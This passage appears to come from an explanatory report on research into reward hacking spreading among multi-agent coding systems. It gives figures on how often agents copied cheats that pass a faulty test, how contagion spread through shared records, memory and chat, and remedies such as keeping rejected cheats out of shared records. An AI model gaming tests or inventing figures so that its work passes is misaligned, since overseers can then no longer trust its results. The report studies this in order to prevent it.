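In the last row, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a recall of more than 99%, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. When a program assigned the labels instead, most agents copied a cheat even though it was marked as rejected.

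Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label signals that the team tolerates cheating, which would explain why the label makes such a difference. The record also shows how to cheat, because it contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. Rejecting the code removes the signal that cheating is tolerated, but the method is still visible in the record.

The effect varies between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that cheating spread between agents through shared memory and written plans as well as through code.

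These results suggest that a supervisor should return a rejected answer to its author and keep it out of the shared record, though Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread. If other agents need to learn from the mistake, the supervisor can send them the rule and the reason. When an honest agent posted a warning naming the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, the number of cheaters fell from 54 to 18 of 84. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

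Replacing an agent that has seen a cheat may also help. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on their next problem, even with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

The supervisor should also make sure an honest answer can pass. If the city's supervisor rejected every report with a blank field, even when the inspection file lacked the figure, it would recreate Vaid's faulty test. A sub-agent could then pass by inventing a distance to the nearest school but not by writing "unknown", and any sub-agent with access to both kinds of report could learn to invent figures.
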